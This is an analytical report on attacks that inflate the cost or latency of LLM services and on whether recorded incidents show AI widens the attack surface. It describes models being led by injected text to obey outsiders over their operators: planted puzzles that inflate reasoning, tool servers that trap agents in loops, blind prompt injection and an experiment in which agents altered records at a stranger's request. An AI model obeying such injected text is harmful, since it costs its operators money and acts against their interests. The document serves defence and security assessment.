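To avoid repeating the attention work on every pass, the server stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, at every layer of the model. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the size of this key-value cache as

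bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is for the key and the value. The heads are parallel attention calculations within a layer, and the head size is the length of each list. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A request with 120,000 tokens takes about 39 GB, and the server normally has to keep all of it until the reply is complete.

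On the same model, the shop's first call for a refund, at 4,040 tokens, would take about 1.3 GB of cache. A server with 200 GB free for the cache after loading the weights could hold about 150 requests of that size, or five of the long ones.

A server would waste most of its capacity if it handled requests one by one, so it groups them into batches and produces a token for every request in the batch each time it reads the model's weights. With older methods, the whole batch had to wait for its longest reply. Modern servers use continuous batching, which lets a waiting request replace a finished one after any token, so a long reply holds one place in the batch without blocking the rest.

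Requests in a batch still share memory. Wang and colleagues model the time for each decoding step as

time per step ≈ (cache data for all running requests ÷ memory speed) + a fixed time.

If the hardware can read 20 terabytes a second, the 39 GB request adds about 2 milliseconds to every step, even for a customer who asked a one-line question. The delays are worse when the cache fills up, because the server then makes new requests wait, or it evicts a running request and later has to reload or recalculate its data.

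### Two requests that look the same to a rate limit

Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The bill then depends on how many tokens each request uses, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the total.

| | Short request | Long request |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 tokens, $0.003 | 100,000 tokens, $0.30 |
| Output | 200 tokens, $0.003 | 20,000 tokens, $0.30 |
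| Total | $0.006 | $0.60 |
| Ten a minute, for a day | $86 | $8,640 |

A limit of ten requests a minute allows both the short requests and the long ones. A limit of 20,000 tokens a minute would allow all ten short requests, which total 12,000 tokens, but not even one of the long ones.

The shop could also limit the length of messages in its chat box. This is easy and worth doing, but the customer's message is often a small part of the bill. In the earlier refund example, a 40-token message led to 12,930 tokens of input because of everything the chat service added and resent. Attackers can therefore run up costs with a short message if they can make the application retrieve more text, the model generate more reasoning tokens, or the agent call more tools.

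### Inflating the model's reasoning

In 2021, before chat assistants were common, researchers described sponge examples, inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible for their length. They started with a collection of inputs, kept those that took longest to process, altered them and tried again. With 50-character inputs, they raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The inputs worked partly by splitting into unusually many tokens and partly by producing long outputs. The researchers processed one input at a time, so the tests don't show how much such inputs would affect other users.

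Reasoning models are a better target for attackers because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and the application's owner pays for these tokens even when nobody sees them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed laborious but harmless puzzles in text that an application would retrieve, along with a pretext for solving them. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answered the user's question, usually as accurately as it would have without the puzzle. An attacker could put such a puzzle in a support ticket to the shop, which would pay for the extra reasoning whenever retrieval added that ticket to a conversation.

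Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on several sets of questions. The largest increase was for OpenAI's o1 on questions about short passages, where the attack raised average reasoning 46-fold, from 160 tokens to 7,440. On questions about longer web pages, the increase was 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. The attack added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiples differ mainly because o1 normally used fewer reasoning tokens on the short passages. At $15 per million tokens, the attack would add about $0.10 to a request in either case.

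Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, although both normally used about 560 on the same questions. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that has learned to generate long reasoning for difficult problems will probably also do so for problems an attacker supplies.

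The results for coding agents vary more. With a puzzle in a skill file (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task), reasoning increased 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code. The abstract of *OverThink* gives a maximum of 17-fold, but the highest figure in the results table is 12.7. Reasoning is only part of the cost. Claude Code's output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545 because the attacked agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles. Every program the agents produced still passed its tests, so a company that checked only the finished work would have missed the attack.

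Three commercial and open-source detectors failed to flag the puzzles, which contain nothing harmful. Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked much better. It cut reasoning from about six times the normal amount to half the normal amount for a general-purpose puzzle, and left it at 1.5 times the normal amount for a puzzle woven into the surrounding text. Kumar and colleagues call the defences they tried largely ineffective, which seems too harsh a judgement of paraphrasing's effect on cost, though accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%.

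The price is a more serious objection. Rewriting a 7,000-token web page means generating about 7,000 tokens, roughly as many as the attack on o1 added. A cheaper model could do the rewriting, but the shop would pay for it on every request, even when no one was attacking.

### Chains of tool calls

A cap on output limits the damage from one model call, but an agent can make many. If each call is capped at M tokens, n calls can produce up to nM tokens. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes how research moved from making a single reply longer to making agents repeat work with their tools, which adds costs that tests of a single call miss.

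In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered a tool server's messages so that agents called the same tool repeatedly and wrote a lot of text each time. The server eventually returned the genuine result, and the agent usually completed its task. Across six models and two sets of tasks, agents wrote about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query.

The headline figure of 658 times comes from Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens instead of 87. Seed-32B wrote more, 85,037 tokens, but that was only about 66 times its usual 1,298. At the illustrative price, these queries would cost $0.86 and $1.28. These amounts are more useful for budgeting than the multiples, which depend heavily on how brief the model usually is. The experiments also used a simulator and simple tasks with one tool each. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite a 6-to-7-fold increase for the attack in *Clawdrain*,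 which used a malicious skill in a setting much closer to a real deployment.

Tool calls also inflate input, because the application resends earlier results with each new call. If the first call sends P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls send a total of

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

Suppose the shop's assistant starts with 4,040 input tokens and each result adds 1,000. Three calls send a total of 15,120 tokens, which cost about $0.05 at $3 per million. Thirty calls send 556,200 tokens, which cost $1.67, so ten times as many calls send almost 37 times as much input.

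Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the answers from a tool that a company has approved. The attacker pads those answers and encourages the agent to ask for more. The most expensive attack session they priced cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal one, and 51 of 69 attack sessions cost more than $0.10. They priced only nine normal sessions, which involved a different task, so the comparison between the two maximums is rough.

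The figure of 14,293 is the ratio of all the input in a session to the input in its first call, so it doesn't mean that the attack cost 14,293 times as much as normal use. The shop's ordinary refund scores 3.2 on the same measure, and a session that starts with a very short prompt can score high without costing much. In a separate comparison, keeping old tool results in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. Amplification tended to be highest in sessions that also ran for many turns.

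Sometimes the software vendor pays for the model, rather than the company using the agent. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on a vendor that charges customers a flat fee. A hostile customer could get the vendor's agent to keep checking on something after it had finished the real task. The agent made up to 93.88 times as many requests, and its work still passed the original checks. In one example, tool calls rose from five to 200, the experimenters' limit. The customer's request and the added tool each looked harmless when reviewed separately. Yu and colleagues searched for effective combinations and report selected tasks, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a typical customer could do.

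### Attacks on the server's schedule

Making a model write longer outputs costs money, but it may not slow down other users. Wang and colleagues first tested an existing long-output attack against vLLM. Even when half to three-quarters of requests were hostile, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for later tokens. They attribute the small slowdown to continuous batching and conclude that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers.

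They then designed an attack on the server's memory. It fills the key-value cache with long replies, then adds just enough work to keep the cache full, so the server repeatedly evicts and restores requests. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and estimates how full the cache is from the timing of replies. The table gives other users' average wait for the first token, with a range where Wang and colleagues tested several attacks.

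| Model | No attack | Existing long-output attacks | Attacks on the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12–1.80 s | 11.05–35.95 s |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 s | 0.13–10.55 s | 97.83–104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.08 s | 0.10–13.29 s | 5.31–16.08 s |

These results qualify Wang and colleagues' own conclusion about earlier attacks, because some of those attacks made other users wait ten seconds or more in this experiment. On DeepSeek, one caused a longer wait than the weaker attack on the cache. Continuous batching seems to protect other users well while memory is free, but much less well once it runs out.

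Each run of the new attack cost the attacker less than a dollar, at prices of $0.50 and $1.50 per million tokens. But the main tests used small models on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory, and the server took requests in order of arrival and had no per-customer memory quota. When Wang and colleagues spread a model across eight GPUs, the extra memory neutralised an attack of the same strength. A small self-hosted server is therefore a much easier target than a large provider's, although other customers' traffic can help the attacker by using up memory at busy times.

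Zhou and colleagues found that their tool-call attack also roughly halved the speed at which a server produced text for normal work running alongside it. In the worst case, the speed fell from 5,093 tokens a second to 1,738. The time spent reading everyone's cache data is a more likely cause than eviction, since the cache was at most 74% full. A customer might see a reply begin promptly and then appear slowly.

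### Token budgets, output caps and fair scheduling

A token budget limits how many tokens each customer can use over a period, and it tracks the cost of running a model far better than a limit on requests. The length of a reply isn't known in advance, so the gateway has to reserve enough tokens for the longest reply it allows and return the unused ones afterwards. The budget also has to count the whole context, not just what the customer typed.

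Attackers can get around a budget by opening more accounts. Wang and colleagues note that per-account limits only slow them, and that limits tied to a person, company or payment method are harder to avoid. If the costly text comes from a planted ticket, the customer whose conversation retrieves it uses up their own allowance on the attacker's puzzle and may be locked out because of something they never saw. The shop therefore also needs to look for documents that keep appearing in unusually expensive conversations.

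An output cap is simpler. The shop's assistant rarely needs more than a few hundred tokens, so a cap of 1,000 would reduce the output cost of a 20,000-token reply from $0.30 to $0.015. The cap has to include hidden reasoning to protect the budget, but then the model may use all 1,000 tokens on a puzzle and return nothing, and the shop still pays for them. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning based only on the user's question, so that retrieved text can't raise it. A question about a late parcel would then get a small allowance whatever the old tickets contained.

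Fair scheduling divides the server's capacity among customers instead of serving requests in order of arrival. A server can also let a small request go ahead of a large one that doesn't yet fit in memory. Wang and colleagues expect such changes to remove most of the waiting that their attack causes, but strict fairness may leave too little capacity for honest customers who need to work with long documents. Requests already running would also keep their memory, so replies could still appear slowly. A memory quota for each customer addresses this problem more directly because it can stop any one customer from filling the cache. Neither measure reduces the bill much, since fair scheduling changes who waits but may leave the server doing just as much work in total.

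### Limits on agent loops and spending

Agents need limits on the whole session because each call may look reasonable by itself. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost of their attack but often failed to stop it, since the agent used most of what the caps allowed. A company should therefore treat a session limit as the amount it is willing to lose per session, and multiply it by the number of sessions an attacker could start.

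Zhang and colleagues tested four controls that act before an agent's next model call. Together, the controls stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three strictness levels. The table shows the results at the middle level, including the effect on legitimate work.

| Control | Middle setting | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 20,000 per call, 50,000 per session | A plain 20,000-token ceiling stopped none of 1,050 runs |
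| Growth monitor | Stops a session when its context suddenly grows | Stopped 2 of 1,050 runs |
| Loop limit | Five tool-using turns in a row | Stopped all 60 long tasks at the sixth turn |
| Spending breaker | $0.10 per session | Stopped 7 of the 60 long tasks |

The growth monitor provided most of the protection and usually acted on the second turn. The 20,000-token ceiling also stopped the six types of attack, without interrupting any legitimate run. It acted later, on average between the fourth and fifth turns, and let through about a quarter of the attack's cost, compared with a twentieth for the growth monitor. A small company may well prefer the ceiling because it is much easier to build and explain.

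The loop limit did badly because the legitimate tasks took 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that also depends on how fast the context is growing, and this stopped none of the 60. The shop's refund takes only three model calls, so a fixed limit of five or six would suit it, but the same limit would be useless for a coding agent that routinely takes 50 steps.

The spending breaker acts only after a call has pushed the total over the limit. In the tests, the total reached at most $0.105 against a limit of $0.10, but at the illustrative prices a single 20,000-token reply costs $0.30, three times the limit. A breaker therefore also needs either an output cap or an advance check of each call's maximum possible cost.

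A fixed spending limit can also stop a task just before it succeeds. In a separate test of 24 tasks, a $0.10 limit let 13 finish and stopped nine others after nine of their ten steps. When completing verified steps could raise the limit to as much as $0.16, 22 tasks finished. Because those agents could also spend more, the test doesn't show that tying the limit to progress helped. It does suggest basing the limit on the cost of a company's longest normal jobs, since spending up to six cents more can finish a task that has already cost ten.

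Summarising old tool results reduces how much text the application resends. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents succeeded in 10 or 11 of 12 cases, depending on the provider, when the application summarised those results, and in 2 of 12 when it deleted them. The application wrote the summaries using fixed rules instead of another model call, so producing them added no model charges.

Few tool servers seem to include such protections. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen MCP projects and found at least one of the four kinds of control in 17, and a limit on cost in only one. This is weak evidence of how well real agents are protected, because the application that runs the agent decides what to send back to the model. The maintainers of MCP's Python software made the same point when they closed Zhang and colleagues' report. The shop should therefore put its limits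 in the chat service or gateway and not expect a tool's supplier to provide them.

### Autoscaling, spending caps and who bears the loss

Because autoscaling responds to any load, fake requests can make a cloud service add resources and charge the customer for them, as Tripwire's *What is EDoS?* explains. Suppose the shop runs its own model on four GPU pods at an invented price of $4 an hour each, or $384 a day. If an attack creates ten times the usual work, the shop has three choices:

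- **No autoscaling.** The bill stays at $384, and customers wait or give up.
- **Autoscaling without a practical maximum.** The service grows to about 40 pods and keeps working, at $3,840 a day.
- **Autoscaling to at most eight pods.** The bill stops at $768, and customers wait once those pods are full.

A higher autoscaling maximum keeps the service running through a larger attack, but it also raises the amount an attacker can make the shop spend. Turning autoscaling off would still be a poor choice for most companies, because it also handles surges of real customers, such as those before a holiday.

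A hard spending cap has the opposite effect. Suppose the shop buys from a provider and sets a cap of $200 a day, more than twice its normal $86. An attacker who sends ten of the long requests a minute spends $6 a minute and reaches the cap in about 33 minutes, after roughly 330 requests. The assistant then stays off for the rest of the day. Without the cap, it would have stayed on, and a full day of the attack would have cost $8,640. Zhang and colleagues describe the same choice for a single agent session, where a budget interrupts the task but running without one leads to runaway cost.

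The shop can make this choice less painful by having smaller limits take effect first. If each customer can use at most $1 a day, an attacker needs 200 accounts to exhaust the $200 cap. An alert also helps because an attack runs up charges much faster than customers do. Normal use costs about $3.60 an hour, so an alert at $20 in any hour leaves plenty of room for busy periods and still goes off within about four minutes of the attack starting. If the provider's billing figures arrive late, the gateway should track spending itself.

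Separate budgets keep an attack on one AI feature from disabling others. If the customer assistant and the staff's document search share a key with one spending cap, an attacker can exhaust the cap through the public chat box and shut off both. With separate keys and caps, staff can still search documents and help customers who can't use the assistant.

As spending approaches the cap, the shop could switch to a cheaper model, stop retrieving old tickets or limit the assistant to order lookups. After that, it could turn the assistant off and send customers to the ticket form they used before. Refunds would take longer, but people could still buy things and ask for help. The shop can therefore set a low cap, while a company whose whole product is an assistant would lose its business for the day if it hit such a cap.

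## Whether recorded attacks show a wider attack surface

The argument that AI features have made cloud-native applications easier to attack has four premises:

1. AI features admit text from more parties.
2. That text can influence privileged actions or costly resources.
3. Existing controls often miss it.
4. Attackers exploit this.

Under Manadhata and Wing's definition, an attack surface grows when a system gains a point of entry, even if nobody ever attacks it. A lack of recorded attacks therefore can't refute the claim that the surface has grown. Attack records can help determine whether the growth has led to thefts and break-ins that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

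### Outsiders' text and what it can influence

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that self-hosted AI software is present in 90% of cloud environments, managed AI services in 81% and self-hosted models in 63%. These figures count installations, though, including any that only a company's data scientists can reach and that therefore take in no text from outsiders.

Customers could write whatever they liked to the shop before it had an assistant, but now their text goes to a model. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes OWASP's description of an attacker who plants text in a support ticket, feedback form or issue tracker to make the user's model act "under its own elevated credentials". The premise about more parties therefore holds in a narrower sense: text from more people now reaches software that can act on it. It fails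 for an assistant that serves only staff and reads only manuals the company wrote.

Strong evidence shows that such text can influence privileged actions. In the TicketOracle experiment, several models changed records on an internal service because a stranger asked them to. The effect on costs can also be large. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that one request can cause "dozens or hundreds of operations", since an agent may call models, query outside services, start cloud workloads and retry failed steps.

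How much harm an attack does depends on the permissions the company gives the agent. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth argues that restricting a deceived agent to a single record turns a breach into "a log entry". This is good advice, but it doesn't refute the premise that AI features widen the attack surface, because the permissions only need limiting if outsiders' text can influence the agent.

Larry Maccherone of Lumenize thinks the advice is mistaken. He argues that an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps, and that companies should improve how quickly agents detect and learn from failures. That may suit an agent that maintains software, but giving the shop's assistant the right to issue refunds would not make it more secure. An attacker also gains more from deceiving an agent that can rewrite its own defences.

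### Controls on text and controls on actions

A login check establishes who is calling and a web firewall looks for known attack patterns, but neither can detect that an ordinary sentence in a ticket will change what a model does. Microsoft had filters built to catch such sentences, and the ReLeak attacks still got past them. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

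Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that three years earlier prompt injection had seemed like SQL injection, a flaw developers could mostly avoid with care. He now considers it unavoidable and says attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Published tests don't clearly support the latter claim, because newer models have usually resisted fixed sets of attacks much better than older ones, though adaptive attacks still succeed against some setups.

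A company can limit what injected text does without recognising it, and this is the best objection to the premise about controls. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval for irreversible steps, and notes that security teams have had these tools for twenty years. Existing controls do often miss injected text, but they can contain its effects where a company has applied them. Mend.io adds that very few companies have a reliable inventory of which AI components can act and what they can reach. Mend.io sells such inventories, but the point is sound, since nobody can restrict an agent they don't know about.

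### What a managed AI service handles

According to CNCF's post on language models in Kubernetes, providers of managed services such as ChatGPT, Claude and most agent platforms handle these controls, including prompt filtering, content moderation and rate limits. This is closest to true for employees who use a finished chat product without connecting it to company data. It is much less true for the shop, which buys a model and builds its own feature around it. The table covers the post's four risks.

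| Risk | What the provider can do | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Train the model to resist it and filter prompts | Decide which text enters the context |
| Data disclosure | Remove strings that look like keys from replies | Check who may see each order |
| Supply chain | Vet the model and patch the model server | Vet its own tools and libraries, and test new model versions |
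| Excessive agency | Offer settings that require approval | Limit what the assistant's account may do |

The supply-chain row best supports the claim. According to the post, nobody can inspect a downloaded model as they would source code, and a model tagged "latest" may behave differently next month. A provider has more staff to address the first problem, and it also patches the model server. Microsoft likewise fixed the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, though customers had no patch to install while they waited.

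The recorded attacks support the claim about rate limits least. Many LLMjacking losses happened on managed services, where thieves used customers' credentials and any rate limits the providers had didn't stop them. Providers set limits partly to protect their own capacity, and a volume of requests they can easily handle may still ruin a small customer financially.

### OWASP's vote and its incident record

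The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, is the largest attempt to compare expert opinion with recorded incidents. Earlier editions ranked risks by judgement alone. For this one, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to sort the incidents, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for about 25%.

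| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Votes drove the rise, according to Mend.io |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom by vote, near the top by incidents |

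The other five entries all fell in rank. Improper output handling, in which other software uses model output unsafely, fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened its definition.

OWASP's project leaders gave the incidents a low weight so that one noisy year couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. That is reasonable for a list meant to guide developers, but it means that first place mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. Suppose the project had simply averaged the two rankings. Prompt injection, first by vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would score

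0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

A risk that came second on both would score 2 and beat it. The project leaders say more broadly that the incidents can move an entry by a tier when the two disagree widely.

The people who run the list also have commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, notes that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam. The project's OWASP announcement lists four new sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI. But the project published a result that conflicts with its first choice, and that is some evidence of good faith.

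The 6,639 incident records are not a count of attacks. A vulnerability database records flaws, many of which researchers find before any attacker does, and a database of AI harms can include cases in which a model was simply wrong. Mend.io says misinformation failures have "no attacker in them at all". A weakness can therefore rank high among the records without evidence that attackers exploit it.

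### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Low success rates on fixed benchmarks show that defences have improved. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further than OWASP and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

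A low count of recorded attacks can't establish that defences are working. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet disclosure ranks high by both incidents and votes. The explanation is also hard to refute, because if a high count shows danger and a low count shows good defence, any count would justify first place. Figures for attempts that defences had stopped would make it much more convincing.

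#### Databases record other things

Vulnerability databases usually list flaws in named products that the maker can fix. If someone tricks the shop's AI assistant into issuing a refund, there is no product to list, and the shop has little reason to publicise the loss. An entry for a flaw in Copilot counts the same as one for a flaw in a little-used library, even though the Copilot flaw may have exposed a great many companies.

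Databases may also emphasize an attack's effect over its method. SearchLeak delivered instructions to Copilot through a link. Its official entry classes the weakness as command injection, but the entry's title describes an information disclosure vulnerability, so a classifier could reasonably have put it under sensitive information disclosure. An injection that made an agent delete files might end up under excessive agency. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one category, some of the missing injections may be in the two categories where votes and incidents agree.

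#### Nobody noticed the attack

Michael Bargury of Zenity argues in *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* that companies can still hide AI breaches from the public, and that most aren't looking for them. Zenity has a commercial interest in this claim too, but the general point is well supported. Dragos's decoys exposed thefts that three AI providers hadn't noticed, and ReLeak would have left few traces in a customer's logs.

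This may explain why all counts are too low, but not why prompt injection ranks so far below other risks. Undercounting would explain the ranking only if injections were harder to notice than other failures. They may be, because an injected agent uses valid credentials to make requests that look normal, whereas people often see a model give a false answer in public.

#### Attackers have easier routes

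An attacker who can use a model server without a password doesn't need prompt injection. Techzine's report on Operation Bizarre Bazaar describes attackers who found open servers through Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines. They began trying to exploit a server within hours of its appearing in the search results. Stolen keys are also convenient because they work the same way every time, whereas an injection may take many tries.

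The availability of easier routes probably explains much of the behaviour of criminals who want computing power or model access. It is a weaker explanation for theft from a well-run company whose servers all require a login, where an email that an assistant will read may be the easiest way in. If this explanation is right, injections should become more common as companies close the simpler routes.

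The way databases label incidents seems to be the best-supported explanation, since SearchLeak is a concrete example. The explanation that attackers have easier routes comes next. The labelling explanation is also the easiest to test, because it requires no new data. OWASP could have people reread a sample of its records and mark the method and effect of each incident. If many of the data leaks began with injected text, prompt injection would move up the incident ranking.

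### Data disclosure and unbounded consumption

OWASP is more confident in ranking sensitive information disclosure second, because practitioners' views match the incident record. Respan, which sells testing tools for AI agents, reports that the category now includes logs, embeddings, tool-call arguments and response times. A category this broad will include many incidents, and some involve no attacker, such as when an employee enters customer data into a model that later repeats it to someone else. The agreement is good evidence that AI features leak data in practice, but much weaker evidence of deliberate theft.

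Unbounded consumption covers denial of service, denial of wallet, and copying a model through repeated queries. Its rise from tenth to sixth is even weaker evidence of attacks if, as Mend.io reports, it came from practitioners' votes. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem. Practitioners may only have been responding to their own bills, which agents can inflate without any attacker.

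OWASP also includes in this category the costs that attackers run up with stolen credentials, which are the best-documented large losses. The category's costly prompts and tool loops have mostly appeared in experiments so far. A company that reads the new rank as a warning about hostile prompts could focus on those and neglect the security of its keys.

### GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions

Decoy servers record what attackers try, so they avoid some of the problems with vulnerability databases. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, ran decoys of the model server Ollama from October 2025 to January 2026 and recorded 91,403 attack sessions.

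Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They probed more than 73 model endpoints, using OpenAI's and Google's request formats. The messages were harmless, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise thinks the operator was probably trying to learn which model would answer without setting off an alarm. The operator seemed to be looking for misconfigured proxies that would give strangers access to commercial models.

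This activity was scanning, and none of it shows that the operator broke into anything. GreyNoise concludes that a professional attacker was building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of exploiting other software, using more than 200 known vulnerabilities between them. That history makes hostile intent likely. But GreyNoise had logged over four million hits from the two addresses, so the AI sessions were probably only about 2% of their recorded activity, and an operator scanning that broadly would eventually scan for AI too.

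In a separate campaign, someone attempted server-side request forgery, which means making a server contact an outside address, partly by giving Ollama a false download location for a model. A reply at the outside address would have confirmed that the attempt worked. The attempts came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thinks the people behind them were probably security researchers or bug hunters, because they used a standard research service to receive the replies.

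The total of 91,403 is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers there were. It shows that strangers are likely to find an exposed model server, which is also true of an exposed database. The study had no decoy imitating an ordinary program for comparison, so it can't show that AI software attracts more attention.

### Wiz's 90 days of decoys

Attackers went much further against decoys that Wiz ran for 90 days. The decoys imitated AI software, including Ollama, the agent-building tools Flowise and Langflow, and LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Attackers ran their own code on some of them, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Wiz doesn't report how many attacks or attackers it recorded, so the study shows which methods attackers use but not how often.

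Some intruders had clearly prepared for AI software. On LiteLLM, they read the master key from the running program's memory, because it wasn't in any file, and searched the places where LiteLLM keeps its settings. They also queried the gateway to find out which model it was using, which would help them decide whether to steal the key or use the model themselves. On Langflow, one attacker hid a mining program in a folder with the same name as the settings folder for Anthropic's Claude Code.

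Wiz observed attackers using a method it calls blind prompt injection. The attacker sends an agent text meant to make it run a command that looks up a particular internet address. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows the agent ran the command, even without seeing its reply. On decoys where this worked, the attackers then fetched further commands from a public text-sharing site, and the successful sessions ended with a mining program.

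The attacks Wiz recorded would be valuable evidence of criminals using prompt injection outside a laboratory, but Wiz didn't capture the wording of any prompt. It saw the commands that ran and reconstructed a likely prompt from published examples. One of the affected programs, Node-RED, lets users run operating-system commands directly, so an attacker who reached an open copy may not have needed to deceive a model. Prompt injection is a plausible explanation for these attacks, especially those on the agent frameworks, but the case for it would be much stronger with a record of the prompts.

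### Flaws in gateways and model servers

Wiz's clearest cases involve ordinary programming errors in the LiteLLM gateway. In one, CVE-2026-59822, the gateway failed to reject invalid login tokens and treated the caller as an unrestricted user, so a single-character token gave full access to the tool servers connected through the gateway. Wiz discovered the flaw and later saw attackers send single-character tokens to its decoys.

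The other, CVE-2026-42271, was in a page for testing a tool server's settings before saving them. The settings include a command that starts the server, and LiteLLM ran whatever command it received. Attackers submitted a fake tool server whose command installed a mining program and then sent back a valid answer, so the test appeared to succeed. Combined with a flaw in the web framework Starlette, the attack needed no login.

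In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Wiz says that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine it with a second flaw. Patching quickly may not be enough. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* reports hundreds of attempts to exploit a different LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, on the day its patch came out.

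| Record | What attackers did | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, two addresses | Asked model servers harmless questions | Scanning only |
| GreyNoise, request forgery | Tried to make servers contact an outside address | Attempts, probably by researchers |
| Zenity Labs | Tried to exploit a new LiteLLM flaw | Attempts that its sensors recorded |
| Wiz | Ran mining programs and looked for keys | Control of decoys |
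| CISA's catalogue | Exploited LiteLLM's test page | Known exploitation, with no count of victims |

Model servers have had similar problems, and these can lead to break-ins. The attack on NEAR AI began with a flaw in the model server SGLang.

#### A control that is also a target

CNCF's post lists LiteLLM first among gateways for enforcing rules on a model. A LiteLLM gateway may hold a key for every model provider a company uses, along with cloud permissions and connections to internal tools. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets all of these and can switch off the rules.

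Suppose ten of the shop's services each hold one provider key, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year. The shop should expect to lose

10 services × 1% × 1 key = 0.1 keys a year.

If it moves all ten keys to a gateway that also has a 1% chance of a break-in, the expected loss is

1 gateway × 1% × 10 keys = 0.1 keys a year.

The average loss is the same, but a break-in would now expose all ten keys at once. On these invented figures, a gateway reduces the expected loss only if it is harder to break into than the services were. It can be, because the shop has one program to patch and watch, and only its own services need to reach it. A gateway open to the internet and still using its default master key would be much worse than no gateway.

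### Whether AI only exposes old flaws

Missing login checks and command injection are much older than language models. Akamai says that even OWASP's 2026 list largely keeps the existing set of risks. One could conclude that AI features have changed little, and that companies just need to apply the security practices they should already have been using.

An old kind of flaw can still widen the attack surface. If the shop installs LiteLLM to support its assistant, the gateway's test page is a new point of entry. The objection does show that such cases aren't evidence of a danger peculiar to language models, because a new payment server or message queue with the same flaws would also widen the surface.

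A recorded attack is better evidence of a wider attack surface if it would have been impossible without the AI feature. The attacks on LiteLLM meet this condition because a company with no AI features has no reason to run LiteLLM. The public Google API keys already existed, but they became far more dangerous once they gave access to Gemini. By contrast, a thief who steals an administrator's cloud key can switch on a model service in an account that never used AI, so that attack doesn't depend on the victim having an AI feature.

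ReLeak passes a stricter version of the test, because the theft would have failed without a model that followed instructions in an email, even with the same mailboxes, files and permissions. But researchers carried out the attack, and Cato knows of no criminal who has done the same. The exploitation recorded on decoys and in CISA's catalogue mostly involves exposed servers, weak logins and unpatched software, which companies already know how to fix.
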